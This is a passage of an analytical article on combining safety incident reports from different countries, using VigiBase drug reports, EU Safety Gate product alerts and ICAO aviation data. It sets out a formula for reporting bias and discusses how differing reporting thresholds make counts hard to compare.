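# Combining safety incident reports from different countries: comparability, underreporting and the case of AI

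## How incident reports reach international databases

An incident report is a record, sent to an authority or database, of an event that caused or could have caused harm. Governments collect such reports on medicines, consumer products and aircraft. They have also pooled them for several decades, because a danger too rare to notice in one country may become visible when many countries combine their reports. Most pooling takes place in federated reporting systems, in which national bodies collect reports under their own rules and pass them to a shared database. Legislators have recently begun to require companies that develop AI systems to report incidents too, and the requirements already differ between jurisdictions.

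*Itraconazole-Associated Fixed Drug Eruption in a Patient With Allergic Bronchopulmonary Aspergillosis* describes how clinicians assessed and reported one adverse drug reaction. The patient, who had a lung disease in which the immune system overreacts to a fungus, took the antifungal drug itraconazole and developed a fixed drug eruption, a patch of inflamed skin that tends to return in the same place whenever the person takes the drug again. The clinicians stopped the drug and gave an antihistamine and a topical antibiotic, and the patient did not need to go into hospital. To judge whether itraconazole was to blame, they used the Naranjo scale, a standard questionnaire that scores the circumstances of a reaction. The eruption had started after the patient took the drug, grown worse with the dose and improved once the patient stopped taking it, and no other agent seemed to explain it. The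 score was 7, which counts as "probable". The clinicians then reported the case to the nearest centre for monitoring adverse drug reactions.

A report can pass from a local centre through a national centre to VigiBase, the WHO's global database. Each country in the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring has a national centre, which should send its reports to Uppsala, Sweden, at least once a quarter in a standard electronic format called E2B, according to the membership terms in Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*. In VigiBase, a patient's rash is recorded as a drug code, a reaction code and a few facts about the patient and the reporter. A rash may also never be reported, because the patient puts up with it or the clinicians treat it without telling anyone.

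### VigiBase

The WHO programme grew out of the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1963 the World Health Assembly invited governments to systematically collect information on serious adverse reactions, especially after a medicine had gone on sale. Ten countries began the programme in 1968. By November 2023 it had 156 full members and 22 associates, according to the St Vincent and the Grenadines Ministry of Health. The scientific and technical work moved to Sweden in 1978. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which the WHO describes as independent, self-funded and non-profit, manages the database on behalf of the WHO and its member states.

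VigiBase held about 42.4 million reports from more than 160 countries at the end of 2025, according to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026). Roughly four in five reports concern medicines and the rest vaccines, based on figures from a year earlier in the profile paper *VigiBase* (2026). Although the database goes back to 1968, some 70% of the reports arrived in the past ten years.

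Who writes the reports depends on the country. In Brazil, any citizen may send one, but health services and companies that hold marketing licences must, according to *Reported Dosing‐Related Medication Errors Involving Systemic Antibiotics in the Brazilian Pharmacovigilance Database*. Consumers supply 53.4% of the reports in FAERS, the main American database for medicines, while physicians supply 70.5% of those in JADER, its Japanese counterpart. Panajotovikj and Mestres left COVID-19 vaccine reports out of these percentages because the vaccination campaigns had distorted the usual pattern. They advise attributing such differences to the reporting systems rather than to the patients, which seems right.

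VigiBase reflects these national habits, and some countries contribute far more reports than others. After Panajotovikj and Mestres removed duplicates (unlinked reports of the same event), 39.5 million reports remained, about 11.1 million of which are also in FAERS. When COVID-19 vaccines are again excluded, 43.7% of VigiBase's reports come from the Americas and 1.6% from the WHO's African Region.

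The reports in VigiBase are suspicions, many of them presumably weaker than the itraconazole case. Staff in Uppsala search them for signals, which are hints of a causal link that doctors did not know about or had little evidence for. Identifying a signal typically takes more than one case report, according to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment*, so the staff and outside clinicians assess series of similar cases. National centres can also use the database and may tell one another about signals they find. Member countries still make decisions such as whether to change a drug's label.

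### Safety Gate

Safety Gate, formerly RAPEX, has been the European Union's rapid alert system for dangerous non-food products since 2003. National market surveillance authorities in the EU and the wider European Economic Area submit alerts after finding a dangerous product and acting against it. Each alert describes the product and its risk so that authorities in other countries can look for it in their own shops and act in turn. They may recall the product, withdraw it from sale, stop it at the border or order an online marketplace to delete the listing. The European Commission counted 4,671 alerts and 5,794 follow-up actions in 2025 (*Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products*, 2026).

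Each alert records an official action, which need not involve an injury. Cosmetics made up 36% of the 2025 alerts, and almost eight in ten of those concerned BMCHA, a synthetic fragrance that the EU has banned because it can harm the reproductive system. This one ingredient therefore accounted for more than a quarter of all alerts that year. An inspector can find it with a laboratory test, without waiting for a customer to fall ill. The number of alerts therefore depends heavily on what the law forbids and what inspectors choose to test. For example, authorities sent their first alerts about nail polish containing TPO in 2025, the year the EU banned the chemical, although the polish may have been no more dangerous than in 2024.

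Alerts have more than doubled since 2022, and the European Commission takes the growth as a sign that the system works better. That may well be true, but more dangerous goods on the market or more inspectors would also increase the number of alerts.

### ADREP and the European Central Repository

Aviation has two shared databases, which differ greatly in what they collect. ADREP, the Accident/Incident Data Reporting system, belongs to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states. The reporting duties come from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty underlying international civil aviation. ICAO's *E2 & Annex 13 Reporting* (2026), a set of training slides, gives a sample case in which a British-registered Boeing 737 flying from London to Perpignan hits a mountainside in southern France, killing everyone aboard. Because the accident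 happened in France, France must notify the states of registry, operator, design and manufacture, which here means Britain and the United States. It must also notify ICAO because the aircraft is a jet; for other types, the duty applies only above 2,250 kg. The notice gives the position, the number of dead, the damage and the dangerous goods in the hold.

A preliminary report follows within 30 days, a step that ICAO intends to abolish. After the investigation, the state that ran it sends a data report, which is the final report in coded form. ICAO wants one for every accident to an aircraft above 2,250 kg. For lesser incidents the limit is 5,700 kg. *Reportable Incidents* notes that Annex 13 only recommends a report for these, when the investigation found something of interest to other states. ICAO admits in *Introduction to ECCAIRS 2* (2026) that a high number of states do not yet fully comply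 with their ADREP duties. Each state sees and controls its own reports in the system, and ICAO can see them all.

ADREP is also the name of a taxonomy, the agreed categories and definitions used to code reports. Since the early 2000s, ICAO has run ADREP on a European program called ECCAIRS. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) later took over the program, and its member states began to receive a rebuilt version, ECCAIRS 2, in 2021. Until then many states had kept separate systems, which made international comparison harder, according to Uniting Aviation's *ECCAIRS 2*. A state can now fill in a free web form or, as ICAO sets out, connect its own system. It can also pay EASA for its own database. One limited to Annex 13 reports costs €10,000 a year, and the full version, which also lets airlines and airports report to the state, costs €55,000 to €183,000 depending on the number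 of reports.

The European Central Repository runs on the same software but takes in far more. Since November 2015, when Regulation 376/2014 began to apply, people who work in European aviation have had to report "occurrences", which are events that endanger an aircraft or a person, or could do so if not corrected. These include near misses as well as accidents. EASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting in Support of Safety Intelligence* (2026) describes the route. A pilot, air traffic controller or baggage loader reports to the employer, and the employer reports to the national authority or to EASA within 72 hours of learning of the event. A common web portal converts the entry into the ECCAIRS taxonomy. Member states then transfer all the safety information in their national databases to the repository, as SKYbrary's *Regulation 376/2014* explains. Any aviation regulator or accident investigator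 in the Union has full access to it, according to a summary by the European Parliament, while countries outside the EASA membership have no access.

In 2024 the European repository received more than 350,000 reports. The entire ADREP archive that ICAO moved from the old software to ECCAIRS 2 held a little over 45,000 records. The gap exists because the European repository collects reports of minor events, which ADREP mostly does not, and not because flying is more dangerous in Europe.

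### From event to record

Countries can differ at every step that leads to a record in any of these databases: exposure, event, recognition, decision to report, coding, transmission and storage.

Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could occur, such as flights, doses or products in use. ICAO can compare the number of accidents with roughly 38 million departures a year, but a VigiBase report does not show how many people took the drug without being harmed.

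Most readers of a statistic want to know about the event itself, and real differences in danger between countries arise at this stage. For example, one country may have older patients or worse runways. All the later steps in the chain concern what people did after the event.

Before anyone can report an incident, somebody has to recognise it. A plane crash is hard to overlook, but a rash that starts some days after a patient takes a new tablet looks like any other rash unless the doctor asks about medicines. Banned fragrances go unnoticed until a laboratory tests for them, so a country with few laboratories will find few of them.

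The next step is the decision to report, which depends partly on law. A reporting threshold is the rule for which events must or may be reported, such as the 2,250 kg limit or Brazil's distinction between citizens and health services. People do not always report events that qualify. The reporting share is the fraction of qualifying events that they do report, and underreporting means a share below one.

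Coding sorts the details of each report into categories, and some countries check reports more closely than others before accepting them. In France, pharmacologists evaluate and validate each report of a drug reaction before it enters the national database, according to *Safety of Inulin and Sinistrin*. Transmission to the international database can take days or months. In the ADREP system, some reports are never sent, so an accident can be properly coded in a national database but missing from the international one. Once reports are stored, the remaining risk is double counting, for instance when a doctor and a manufacturer each report the same patient.

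Losses at each step of the chain multiply. Suppose two countries each give a million doses of a drug that harms one patient in 10,000, causing 100 reactions in each country. In the first, doctors recognise half of the reactions and report a fifth of those, which makes ten reports. In the second, they recognise a quarter and report one in twenty-five of those, which makes one report. The report frequency, meaning reports per unit of exposure, is ten per million doses in the first country and one per million in the second, although the drug is equally dangerous in both. Dividing by exposure does not make these figures comparable, because two figures are comparable only when a difference between them reflects a difference in the events and not in how the events were defined, found, reported or counted.

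### What pooling is for

How much underreporting matters depends on what the pooled reports are used for. VigiBase exists mainly to spot rare hazards. WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification* explains that clinical trials involve relatively few people for a short time, so some side effects emerge only when a large and varied population takes the medicine. Any single national system would hold too few informative reports on some uncommon drug combinations, such as the cancer drug and blood thinner studied in *Haemorrhagic event reporting with concomitant gemcitabine and warfarin*. The usual way to find such hazards is disproportionality analysis, which tests whether a product and a type of harm are reported together more often than the rest of the database would predict. It can work even when only a small share of cases is reported, since a few dozen good reports may be enough to raise the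 question of whether the product causes the harm.

The quality of the figures matters even less when reports are used to warn others. A Safety Gate alert about one toy is useful even if inspectors missed many others, provided that it arrives quickly and identifies the product. The European Commission runs a web crawler that searches online shops for products already listed on Safety Gate. In 2025 it scanned more than 1.6 million websites and found over 20,800 such products. ICAO's notification rules are useful in a similar way because they bring news of a crash to the state that oversees the aircraft's design.

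Measuring trends is harder, since the thresholds and the share of incidents reported have to stay steady from year to year. Large airliners come closest to meeting that condition, but even their trend depends on who is counting. ICAO recorded 85 accidents in 2025, down from 95, and 4 fatal accidents, down from 10. According to TTR Weekly's *IATA releases 2025 Safety Report* (2026), IATA, the airlines' trade association, recorded 51 accidents, down from 54, and 8 fatal ones, up from 7. Both bodies put the year's traffic at between 38 and 39 million flights. They evidently differ on which flights or events to count, and therefore on whether fatal accidents became rarer.

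Ranking countries is the most demanding use of incident reports, because every step in the reporting process would have to work the same way in each country. *Cross-national disparities in drug interaction reporting and assessment between Switzerland and Austria* still uses VigiBase reports as indicators of how well the two national systems perform, which is a more modest aim than ranking the safety of their medicines. EASA goes further and treats reports per 1,000 airport movements, which have been between 32 and 35 across Europe in recent years, as a measure of a state's safety culture, with a higher rate considered better. This is plausible for minor occurrences, since crews who trust the system will report small faults. But a country may have a high rate because its crews report more openly than its neighbour's or because it has more faults, and it is impossible to tell which from the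 rate alone.

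## When counts from different countries can be compared

A country's report count depends partly on how much harm occurs and partly on how hard people look for harm and how readily they report it. A short formula separates the two:

N = E × r × t × d × s × k

N is the number of reports that a country files in a year, and E is exposure. The true event rate, r, is the number of events per unit of exposure, using one definition for every country. A share t of those events lies above the country's reporting threshold. People recognise a share d of the qualifying events and report a share s of the recognised ones. The average number of reports per reported event is k, which exceeds one when there are duplicates. The reporting share is d × s, and the report frequency is N / E.

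Dividing one country's count by another's gives:

N₁ / N₂ = (r₁ / r₂) × M, where M = (E₁ t₁ d₁ s₁ k₁) / (E₂ t₂ d₂ s₂ k₂)

The ratio of the counts equals the ratio of the true rates only if the mismatch M is one. That happens when every other factor is the same in both countries, or when the differences happen to cancel, as they would if one country had twice the exposure and half the reporting share. Nobody can tell from the counts whether the differences have cancelled. Two counts are therefore strictly comparable when M equals one or when analysts know M and can divide it out. Exposure is often the only part of M that they know, because governments record the number of flights and parcels, while rashes that no doctor recognised are missing from the data.

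M is rarely exactly one, but a comparison can be useful despite some mismatch. If M is known to lie between a half and two, a tenfold gap in reports implies at least a fivefold gap in danger, but a 30% gap does not show which country is more dangerous.

The safer of two countries can file more reports. In an invented example, each country has 10 million phone chargers in use, some of which overheat.

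| | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chargers in use (E) | 10 million | 10 million |
| Overheating incidents per million chargers (r) | 20 | 60 |
| Share above the threshold (t) | 100% | 25% |
| Share recognised (d) | 60% | 80% |
| Share of those reported (s) | 50% | 20% |
| Reports per reported event (k) | 1.5 | 1 |
| Reports (N) | 90 | 24 |

Country 1 requires a report whenever a charger overheats, while Country 2 requires one only if a charger burns someone or starts a fire. People notice fires more readily than overheating, so Country 2 recognises a larger share of its qualifying events. Country 1's chargers are three times as safe, yet it files almost four times as many reports, because M is 4 × 0.75 × 2.5 × 1.5, or 11.25. The two countries differ by no more than a factor of four on any one component of M.

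The formula strictly holds for one type of incident at a time. A national total adds up the results for many types, each with its own threshold and chance of recognition. If one country looks mainly for banned cosmetics and another mainly for faulty cars, their totals may be similar by coincidence.

### Four uses of the same reports

Whether a large M matters depends on what people want from the reports. They can learn from a single case even if none of the factors is constant. *Product safety in the EU*, Pietiläinen's analysis for a testing company, describes Easter-themed earrings that an authority in the EU flagged in 2025. The earrings were 94% cadmium, a carcinogenic metal with a legal limit of 0.01%. That alert is useful whatever the values of t, d and s.

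Detecting a new hazard takes several cases, so t, d and s must be well above zero in at least one country, though they may differ between countries. Analysts also need a rough estimate of k, or they will count five reports about one patient as five patients. Disproportionality analysis works best when people are about as likely to report the suspected harm with one product as with another, and a burst of news coverage about one drug can make reporting uneven.

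Counts from one country can show a trend whatever the values of t, d, s and k, as long as those values stay the same from year to year and exposure is either constant or known. Country 1 reports only 30% of its overheating chargers, but if its reports fell from 90 to 45 and nothing else changed, the danger would have halved.

Safety Gate does not meet this condition between 2024 and 2025, because the EU's General Product Safety Regulation began to apply on 13 December 2024. As the European Commission's *The Safety Gate Rapid Alert System in 2024* (2025) explains, businesses must now use an online portal to report accidents caused by product defects, and consumers have a new channel of their own. Both changes probably help authorities identify a greater number of dangerous products, so a rise in any member state's alerts in 2025 may be partly due to them.

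To rank countries, analysts need t, d, s and k to be the same in each country, or need to know how they differ. They also need exposure measured in the same units and a similar mix of incident types. If a country reports a tenth of its incidents every year, its counts will show its trend correctly, but its rank will be misleading if other countries report a different share.

### From few alerts to a safe market

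Safety Gate's country totals make it easy to rank countries. *Record number of dangerous products intercepted by the EU in 2025*, by Iraola Iribarren, reports that Italy sent 1,193 of the 4,671 alerts in 2025, Germany 465 and France 455. Iceland sent five, Romania two and Greece none.

Observers disagree on whether a high number of alerts is good or bad. Hungary's consumer protection authority, in NATCP's *Screening of dangerous products*, presents the country's 317 alerts as sixth place in Europe, ahead of Poland, Austria and Romania. Yet Stieffatre, in *2025, a record year for hazard alerts on products entering EU*, calls Italy, which came first, "a poor performer". Adjusting for population does not settle the matter. It would put Hungary above Italy, and Iceland, with five alerts and fewer than 400,000 people, would have roughly 13 per million inhabitants, against between five and six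 in Germany. Few people would conclude from this that shopping is more dangerous in Iceland than in Germany.

The opposite inference, from few alerts to a safe market, can seem more natural. Applied to Greece, it needs something like the following premises:

1. Greece sent no alerts in 2025, whereas Italy sent 1,193.
2. Greek and Italian inspectors look equally hard, and at the same kinds of goods.
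3. An authority that finds a dangerous product sends an alert about it.
4. A country's alerts mainly concern dangers to its own consumers.
5. Therefore Greek consumers meet fewer dangerous products than Italian consumers do.

Premise 1 is true, but premise 2 is almost certainly false. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, finds that enforcement varies significantly across member states and that many authorities cannot carry out enough inspections for the size of the market. The European Commission's *The 2026 Annual Single Market and Competitiveness Report* (2026) also criticises "uneven national control performance". The median member state made 102 product investigations per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before. At that rate, a country of ten million people would make about a thousand a year, covering all types of product.

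Inspectors in different countries also focus on different products. In 2024 cosmetics made up 94% of Italy's alerts, while motor vehicles made up half of Germany's and all of Portugal's, according to the European Commission's *Safety Gate 2024* (2025). Italy sent more alerts than Germany in 2025, but if each country's proportions were the same as in 2024, Italy sent only about 70 alerts about products other than cosmetics, while Germany sent more than 400.

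Romania's figures are even harder to reconcile with premise 2. In 2024 cosmetics, electrical appliances and toys made up 53%, 16% and 13% of its alerts. The smallest total that gives those rounded percentages is 32, so Romania must have sent at least 32 alerts that year, but it sent only two in 2025. A change in what the authorities did is a much more likely explanation than a sixteenfold improvement in the safety of products in its shops within a year.

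Premise 3 fails because of how Safety Gate handles repeat finds. An authority that finds a product already in the system files a follow-up instead of a new alert. If Italy flags a shampoo sold in ten countries, the other nine can add only follow-ups, however many bottles they seize. Greek inspectors could therefore have had a busy year without sending an alert. The duty to alert also depends on how serious a risk the national authority thinks the product poses.

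As for premise 4, goods circulate freely within the EU, and an online shop that delivers to Milan may well deliver to Athens. An Italian alert about a Chinese charger is therefore evidence about the Greek market too. Alerts also don't correspond to a fixed amount of danger, since each may cover a few items or a great many. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, notes in *EU must step up its efforts to curb the high number of unsafe products* (2026) that nobody can know how many units a notification covers.

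A count of zero could be informative if it were reported with the number of checks made. When inspectors pick products at random and find nothing dangerous in n checks, they can be 95% confident that the dangerous share is below roughly 3/n. That limit is about one product in ten after 30 checks and one in a thousand after 3,000.

The EU counts investigations in a separate database, but those counts are also incomplete. The European Commission's *Market surveillance* warns that some countries probably underreported their investigations in the early years, which partly explains the strong growth in the counts since 2019. Authorities also focus their checks on goods they already suspect. This helps them find dangerous products, but it means that the proportion of dangerous goods among those checked is not a reliable estimate of the proportion among all goods on sale.

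### How a ban on one fragrance produced alerts

BMHCA, also known as Lilial, was a common ingredient in perfumes and lotions until the EU banned it in March 2022. The ban did not change how harmful a lotion containing it was. In the formula, the ban raised t for such products from zero to one and did not change r, provided that r counts every product containing the fragrance. Alerts rose from none to well over a thousand a year, even though exposure probably fell as manufacturers changed their recipes and shops sold off old stock.

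The rest of the increase came from inspectors' choices. The European Commission attributes the growth in chemical alerts in 2023 and 2024 to closer monitoring of cosmetics. This monitoring is cheap. Pietiläinen found that authorities had identified virtually all of the more than 1,450 products flagged in 2025 from the ingredient list alone, so a shortage of laboratories cannot explain why some countries find so few. The same chemist's shop can produce dozens of alerts or none, depending on whether the authority makes it a priority to send someone to read the labels.

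These alerts greatly affect the yearly totals. Safety Gate received about 2,000 to 2,450 alerts a year from 2012 to 2022. The total then rose from 2,117 in 2022 to 4,671 in 2025, an increase of 2,554. BMHCA first appeared in the statistics late in 2022, so by Pietiläinen's count it accounts for more than half of that increase. The European Commission's percentages imply slightly fewer BMHCA alerts, about 1,300, which is still around half.

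That leaves more than 1,000 additional alerts a year that did not involve the fragrance. Based on the European Commission's percentages for 2024, BMHCA alerts had already reached about 1,400 that year, so they contributed little or nothing to the further rise in 2025. Toys and electrical appliances contributed more. Pietiläinen found that serious-risk alerts rose by about 21% for toys and 47% for electrical appliances. Authorities flagged 28 toys sold on the online marketplace Temu, compared with two in 2024, but they had also begun to focus more on toys sold on such marketplaces.

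### Rival readings of the record total

The European Commission's *Increased action against dangerous products in the EU in 2025* (2026) in effect attributes the record total to d and s, saying that the increase in alerts and follow-ups "shows the growing effectiveness of the alert system". Iraola Iribarren's article attributes the same total to r, taking it to mean that creams, toys and phone chargers coming to Europe "have never been more dangerous".

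BEUC replies that the statistics cannot show whether products have become less safe or controls have improved. This is correct, since one number cannot determine the formula's six unknowns. BEUC then argues, somewhat inconsistently, that the high number of dangerous products in circulation makes it urgent to stop them at the EU's borders. That may be good policy, but the number of alerts is weak evidence for it.

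Exposure has also changed a great deal. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, gives figures for customs checks on product compliance and for parcels worth up to €150 that enter the EU, most of them online orders. The last column shows alerts divided by parcels.

| Year | Alerts | Low-value parcels | Customs checks per million imports | Alerts per billion parcels |
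|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,117 | 1.4 billion | 203 | about 1,510 |
| 2023 | 3,412 | 2.4 billion | 124 | about 1,420 |
| 2024 | 4,137 | 4.6 billion | 82 | about 900 |
| 2025 | 4,671 | 5.8 billion | no figure | about 805 |

Alerts more than doubled, but parcels quadrupled, so alerts per parcel fell by almost half. This does not necessarily mean that parcels have become safer, because customs officers checked a much smaller share of imports in 2024 than in 2022, which Ashton attributes to the growing number of shipments. Parcels are also a poor measure of exposure for much of what Safety Gate covers, since at least 1,648 of the 2025 alerts concerned products from within the European Economic Area, which do not pass through customs.

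The European Commission has better evidence for the narrower claim that authorities are making more use of one another's alerts. Authorities filed 4,279 follow-ups in 2024 and 5,794 in 2025, or 1.03 and 1.24 per alert. These figures call for some caution because 69% of the 2024 follow-ups concerned motor vehicles, where recalls were already well organised, and a large carmaker's recall can produce follow-ups in many countries at once. In its single market report of January 2026, the Commission still called the performance of EU market surveillance "insufficient".

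To find out whether products have become more dangerous, authorities would have to buy a random sample of the same kinds of goods every year and test it in the same way. In the EU-wide control of April to June 2025, customs and market surveillance authorities instead examined toys and small electronic devices from four major marketplaces, choosing these goods because the risk of non-compliance was particularly high. They found that 55% broke EU rules and that 84% of the products they sent to laboratories were dangerous. Because of how the goods were chosen, these percentages do not apply to toys and electronics in general.

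## Which events must be reported

In the formula, t is the share of events that lie above a country's reporting threshold. Lawmakers set this threshold by deciding whether an event must have caused harm or only been capable of causing it, how severe the harm must be, how strongly someone must suspect that the medicine, product or aircraft caused it, and who judges whether an event qualifies. Countries that differ only in who judges can still file very different numbers of reports. The main systems make these four choices as follows.

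| Type of report | Actual or possible harm | Minimum severity | Causal link | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, countries that collect suspected reactions | Actual | Any harmful response | At least possible | Whoever reports |
| Medicines, United States | Actual | Any adverse event | None needed | Analysts, afterwards |
| Safety Gate alerts | Possible | "Serious" risk, for the duty to alert | A plausible path from defect to injury | National authority |
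| Accident reports from businesses in the EU | Actual | Death or serious effects on health | Linked to use of the product | The business |
| ICAO accidents | Actual | Serious injury, major damage or a missing aircraft | Linked to the operation of the aircraft | The state, then ICAO's experts |
| ICAO serious incidents | Possible | High probability of an accident | Linked to the operation of the aircraft | The state, then ICAO's experts |
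| EU aviation occurrences | Either | Any danger to an aircraft or person | A safety-related event | Staff and their employers |

### Suspected reactions and adverse events

For medicines, the most awkward difference between countries is whether a report requires suspicion that the drug caused the harm. *A Sex- and Gender-Based Analysis of Adverse Drug Reactions*, a review of national databases, gives the definitions used by the International Council for Harmonisation, which writes common technical standards for medicines regulators. An adverse event is any "untoward medical occurrence" during treatment, whether or not the drug caused it. An adverse drug reaction is a harmful and unintended response to the drug at a normal dose. If a patient on a new antibiotic falls downstairs and breaks a wrist, the injury is an adverse event, but it is a reaction only if the antibiotic made the patient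 dizzy. Harm from an accidental overdose is an adverse event but, under this definition, not a reaction.

VigiBase contains reports of both suspected reactions and adverse events in general. Some countries send it only suspected reactions, meaning those with at least a possible causal link to the drug, according to *Analysis of Hepatobiliary Disorder Reports Associated With the Use of Herbal Medicines*. The United States, which supplied almost half of the database's reports at the time of that study, collects any adverse event "whether or not considered drug related". The European Union collects only suspected cases, according to the European Medicines Agency's description of its own database, EudraVigilance. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because a doctor or patient who takes the trouble to report an event usually suspects the drug.

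It can still be large enough to matter. Suppose that in each of two countries, a million people take a drug that damages the liver in 20 of them, and another 80 develop liver trouble for unrelated reasons. If everyone reports every case that qualifies, the country that collects any adverse event receives 100 reports. In the country that collects only suspected reactions, doctors might rule out three quarters of the unrelated cases and report the other 20 along with the 20 the drug caused, for a total of 40. The first country's total is then 2.5 times the second's, although the drug is equally dangerous in both. Both totals are at least double the number of cases the drug caused.

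Mixing the two kinds of report can also distort a disproportionality analysis, even though that method does not depend on the total number of cases. In another invented example, drug X has no effect on the heart. Heart attacks make up a larger share of reports in the any-event country, because they are common and people there can report them without suspecting a drug.

| | Heart attacks in reports on drug X | Heart attacks in reports on other drugs |
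|---|---|---|
| Suspicion-only country | 2 of 100 (2%) | 198 of 9,900 (2%) |
| Any-event country | 90 of 900 (10%) | 910 of 9,100 (10%) |
| Both countries pooled | 92 of 1,000 (9.2%) | 1,108 of 19,000 (5.8%) |

Within each country, heart attacks appear in reports about drug X as often as in reports about other drugs. In the pooled data they appear almost 1.6 times as often, because most reports about drug X come from the any-event country. Analysts can avoid this distortion by comparing drugs within each country before combining the results.

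It is harder to tell which individual reports describe real reactions. In the herbal medicine study, which covered liver and bile disorders, 18% of the serious reports listed jaundice as the reason for taking the herb. Jaundice is itself a sign of liver trouble, so some of these patients may have been ill before they took anything, or someone may have entered the jaundice in the wrong field. Because the researchers did not have the written case descriptions, they could not tell which had happened and did not assess causality case by case.

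The wider American threshold nevertheless seems preferable for early detection, as long as the record shows whether the reporter suspected the drug. VigiBase exists to find reactions that nobody expects yet, and doctors are most likely to dismiss those as coincidence. A threshold that depends on suspicion works best for harms that doctors already know about.

### When a product's risk is "serious"

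A Safety Gate alert concerns possible harm, so an authority has to estimate how likely an injury is before one has happened. When the authority takes a measure against a product, it must send an alert if the risk is serious and may send one if the risk is lower. National totals can therefore mix mandatory and voluntary alerts.

Businesses face a different threshold under the same General Product Safety Regulation. They must report accidents in which the use of a product led to a death or to serious effects on someone's health and safety, according to Denmark's product safety authority (Sikkerhedsstyrelsen, 2025). An authority can thus issue an alert about a charger that overheats without hurting anyone, even though the manufacturer has no accident to report.

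Since 13 December 2024, authorities have had to decide whether a risk is serious using the binding criteria in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024). The Commission's later guidelines on the General Product Safety Regulation are for businesses and do not replace these criteria. Many accounts of the method describe the older guidelines in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019), which belonged to the old product safety directive.

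An assessor begins with a harm scenario, in which a defect leads to an accident that injures someone. The assessor starts with an intended user who uses the product in a foreseeable way, and may divide the scenario into up to five steps. The assessor rates the injury's severity from 1, for which first aid is normally enough, to 4, which covers death, harm to reproduction and disability of more than about 10%. The assessor then estimates the probability of each step, multiplies the probabilities and looks up the result in a grid.

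For a level 4 injury, the risk is serious if its probability over the product's lifetime is above 1 in 10,000. The limit is 1 in 1,000 for level 3 and 1 in 100 for level 2. A level 1 injury never makes a risk serious. If a product has several scenarios, the one with the highest risk level determines the product's risk level.

The 2019 guidelines apply the method to a socket protector, a plastic cover that stops small children from pushing metal objects into an electrical socket. The holes in this protector are so narrow that a plug can get stuck and pull the whole cover out of the wall. The current grid gives the same risk levels as the old one for the three scenarios in the guidelines:

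| Scenario | Severity | Probability | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The protector comes out and an electric shock kills a child | 4 | about 1 in 5,900 | Serious |
| The protector comes out and a child suffers a second-degree burn | 1 | about 1 in 2,000 | Low |
| The socket is unprotected and an electric shock kills a child | 4 | about 1 in 27,000 | High |

The probability in the top row is the product of seven estimates:

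9/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/2 × 3/10 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 27/160,000

These are, in order, the chances that the plug pulls out the protector, that nobody notices, that a child is playing with a thin metal object, that the child is alone, that the child pushes the object into the socket, that it touches a live part and that the shock is fatal. An assessor would now have to merge some of the steps to stay within the limit of five. By these figures, a fatal accident is 4.5 times as likely with the protector as without it. The guidelines assume that the child is alone half the time when the socket has a protector and 1% of the time when it doesn't, presumably because parents watch a socket more closely when they know it is open.

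Two authorities could easily disagree about this product. An authority that considers a fatal shock after the protector comes out must send an alert. Another might consider only burns, calculate correctly, and rate the risk as low. The rule that the highest risk level counts does not help if an assessor never thought of the worst scenario.

The authorities could also agree on the scenario but differ on one estimate. If one of them assumes that parents overlook the missing protector one time in twenty instead of one in ten, the probability falls to about 1 in 12,000, the risk is high instead of serious, and the alert becomes optional. Some products are further from the threshold between risk levels. For a candle containing seeds that can catch fire, the European Commission's 2019 guidelines reduce the estimate for one step fifty-fold, and the risk remains serious. The guidelines recommend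 this kind of sensitivity check and acknowledge that different assessors may reach different conclusions.

BAuA's *Safety Gate*, a guide by Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, calls risk assessment "a subjective process". Its example is a hammer whose weak head can break and blind the user in one eye. The probability is 1/10 that the hammer's head breaks, 1/10 that a piece hits the user, 1/3 that it strikes the user's head and 1/20 that it strikes the eye. Multiplied together, these give a probability of 1 in 6,000. Blindness in one eye is a level 3 injury, so the risk counts as high, a level that does not require an alert. Yet the hammer was real, and an authority had notified it, as number 125/06, before the 2019 guidelines existed.

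Under the European Commission's 2024 criteria, an authority that disagrees with the risk level in another authority's alert must explain its own assessment in a follow-up, so readers can find two official risk levels for the same product. The Commission checks notifications for completeness and can change their type, but it accepts no liability for their accuracy.

The 2024 criteria reduce the room for disagreement by listing cases in which authorities must presume a serious risk. The list includes toys for children under three with small parts that can come loose, electrical products with defective components that can cause a shock or fire, products with a banned chemical, and anything a company has voluntarily recalled. Under the 2019 guidelines, breaking a legal limit did not automatically make a risk serious. The new presumption probably changed little for the fragrance BMHCA, because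 authorities were already sending many alerts about it. It may well have increased the number of alerts about voluntary recalls, which is one more reason not to read the rise in alerts between 2024 and 2025 as a rise in danger.

The list may even cover the hammer, because authorities must also presume a serious risk when a level 3 or 4 injury is "probable" and users cannot reasonably be expected to protect themselves. Someone hanging a picture cannot see that the steel is too weak. But it is unclear whether a chance of 1 in 6,000 makes the injury probable, and two authorities could decide differently.

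One weakness of the grid is that it rates the risk from a single item and ignores how many people own one. In 2019, the European Commission gave the example of a household appliance with a less than one in a million chance of causing a fatal fire. The risk is low, but if a company has sold millions of them, deaths are almost inevitable. If 5 million appliances each had a 1 in 2 million chance, one would expect two or three fatal fires. The presumption for defective electrical products now covers many such cases, but a rare mechanical fault in a very popular product could still fall below the threshold.

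### Accidents, serious incidents and occurrences

Aviation relies more on facts that investigators can observe. Under ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), the current edition of Annex 13, an accident to an aircraft with people on board must happen between the time when the first person boards for a flight and the time when everyone has left. It must also meet one of three conditions:

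- Someone dies or suffers a serious injury from being in the aircraft, touching any part of it or being exposed to its jet blast.
- The aircraft suffers damage that weakens its structure or affects how it flies, and that would normally require a major repair.
- The aircraft is missing or completely inaccessible.

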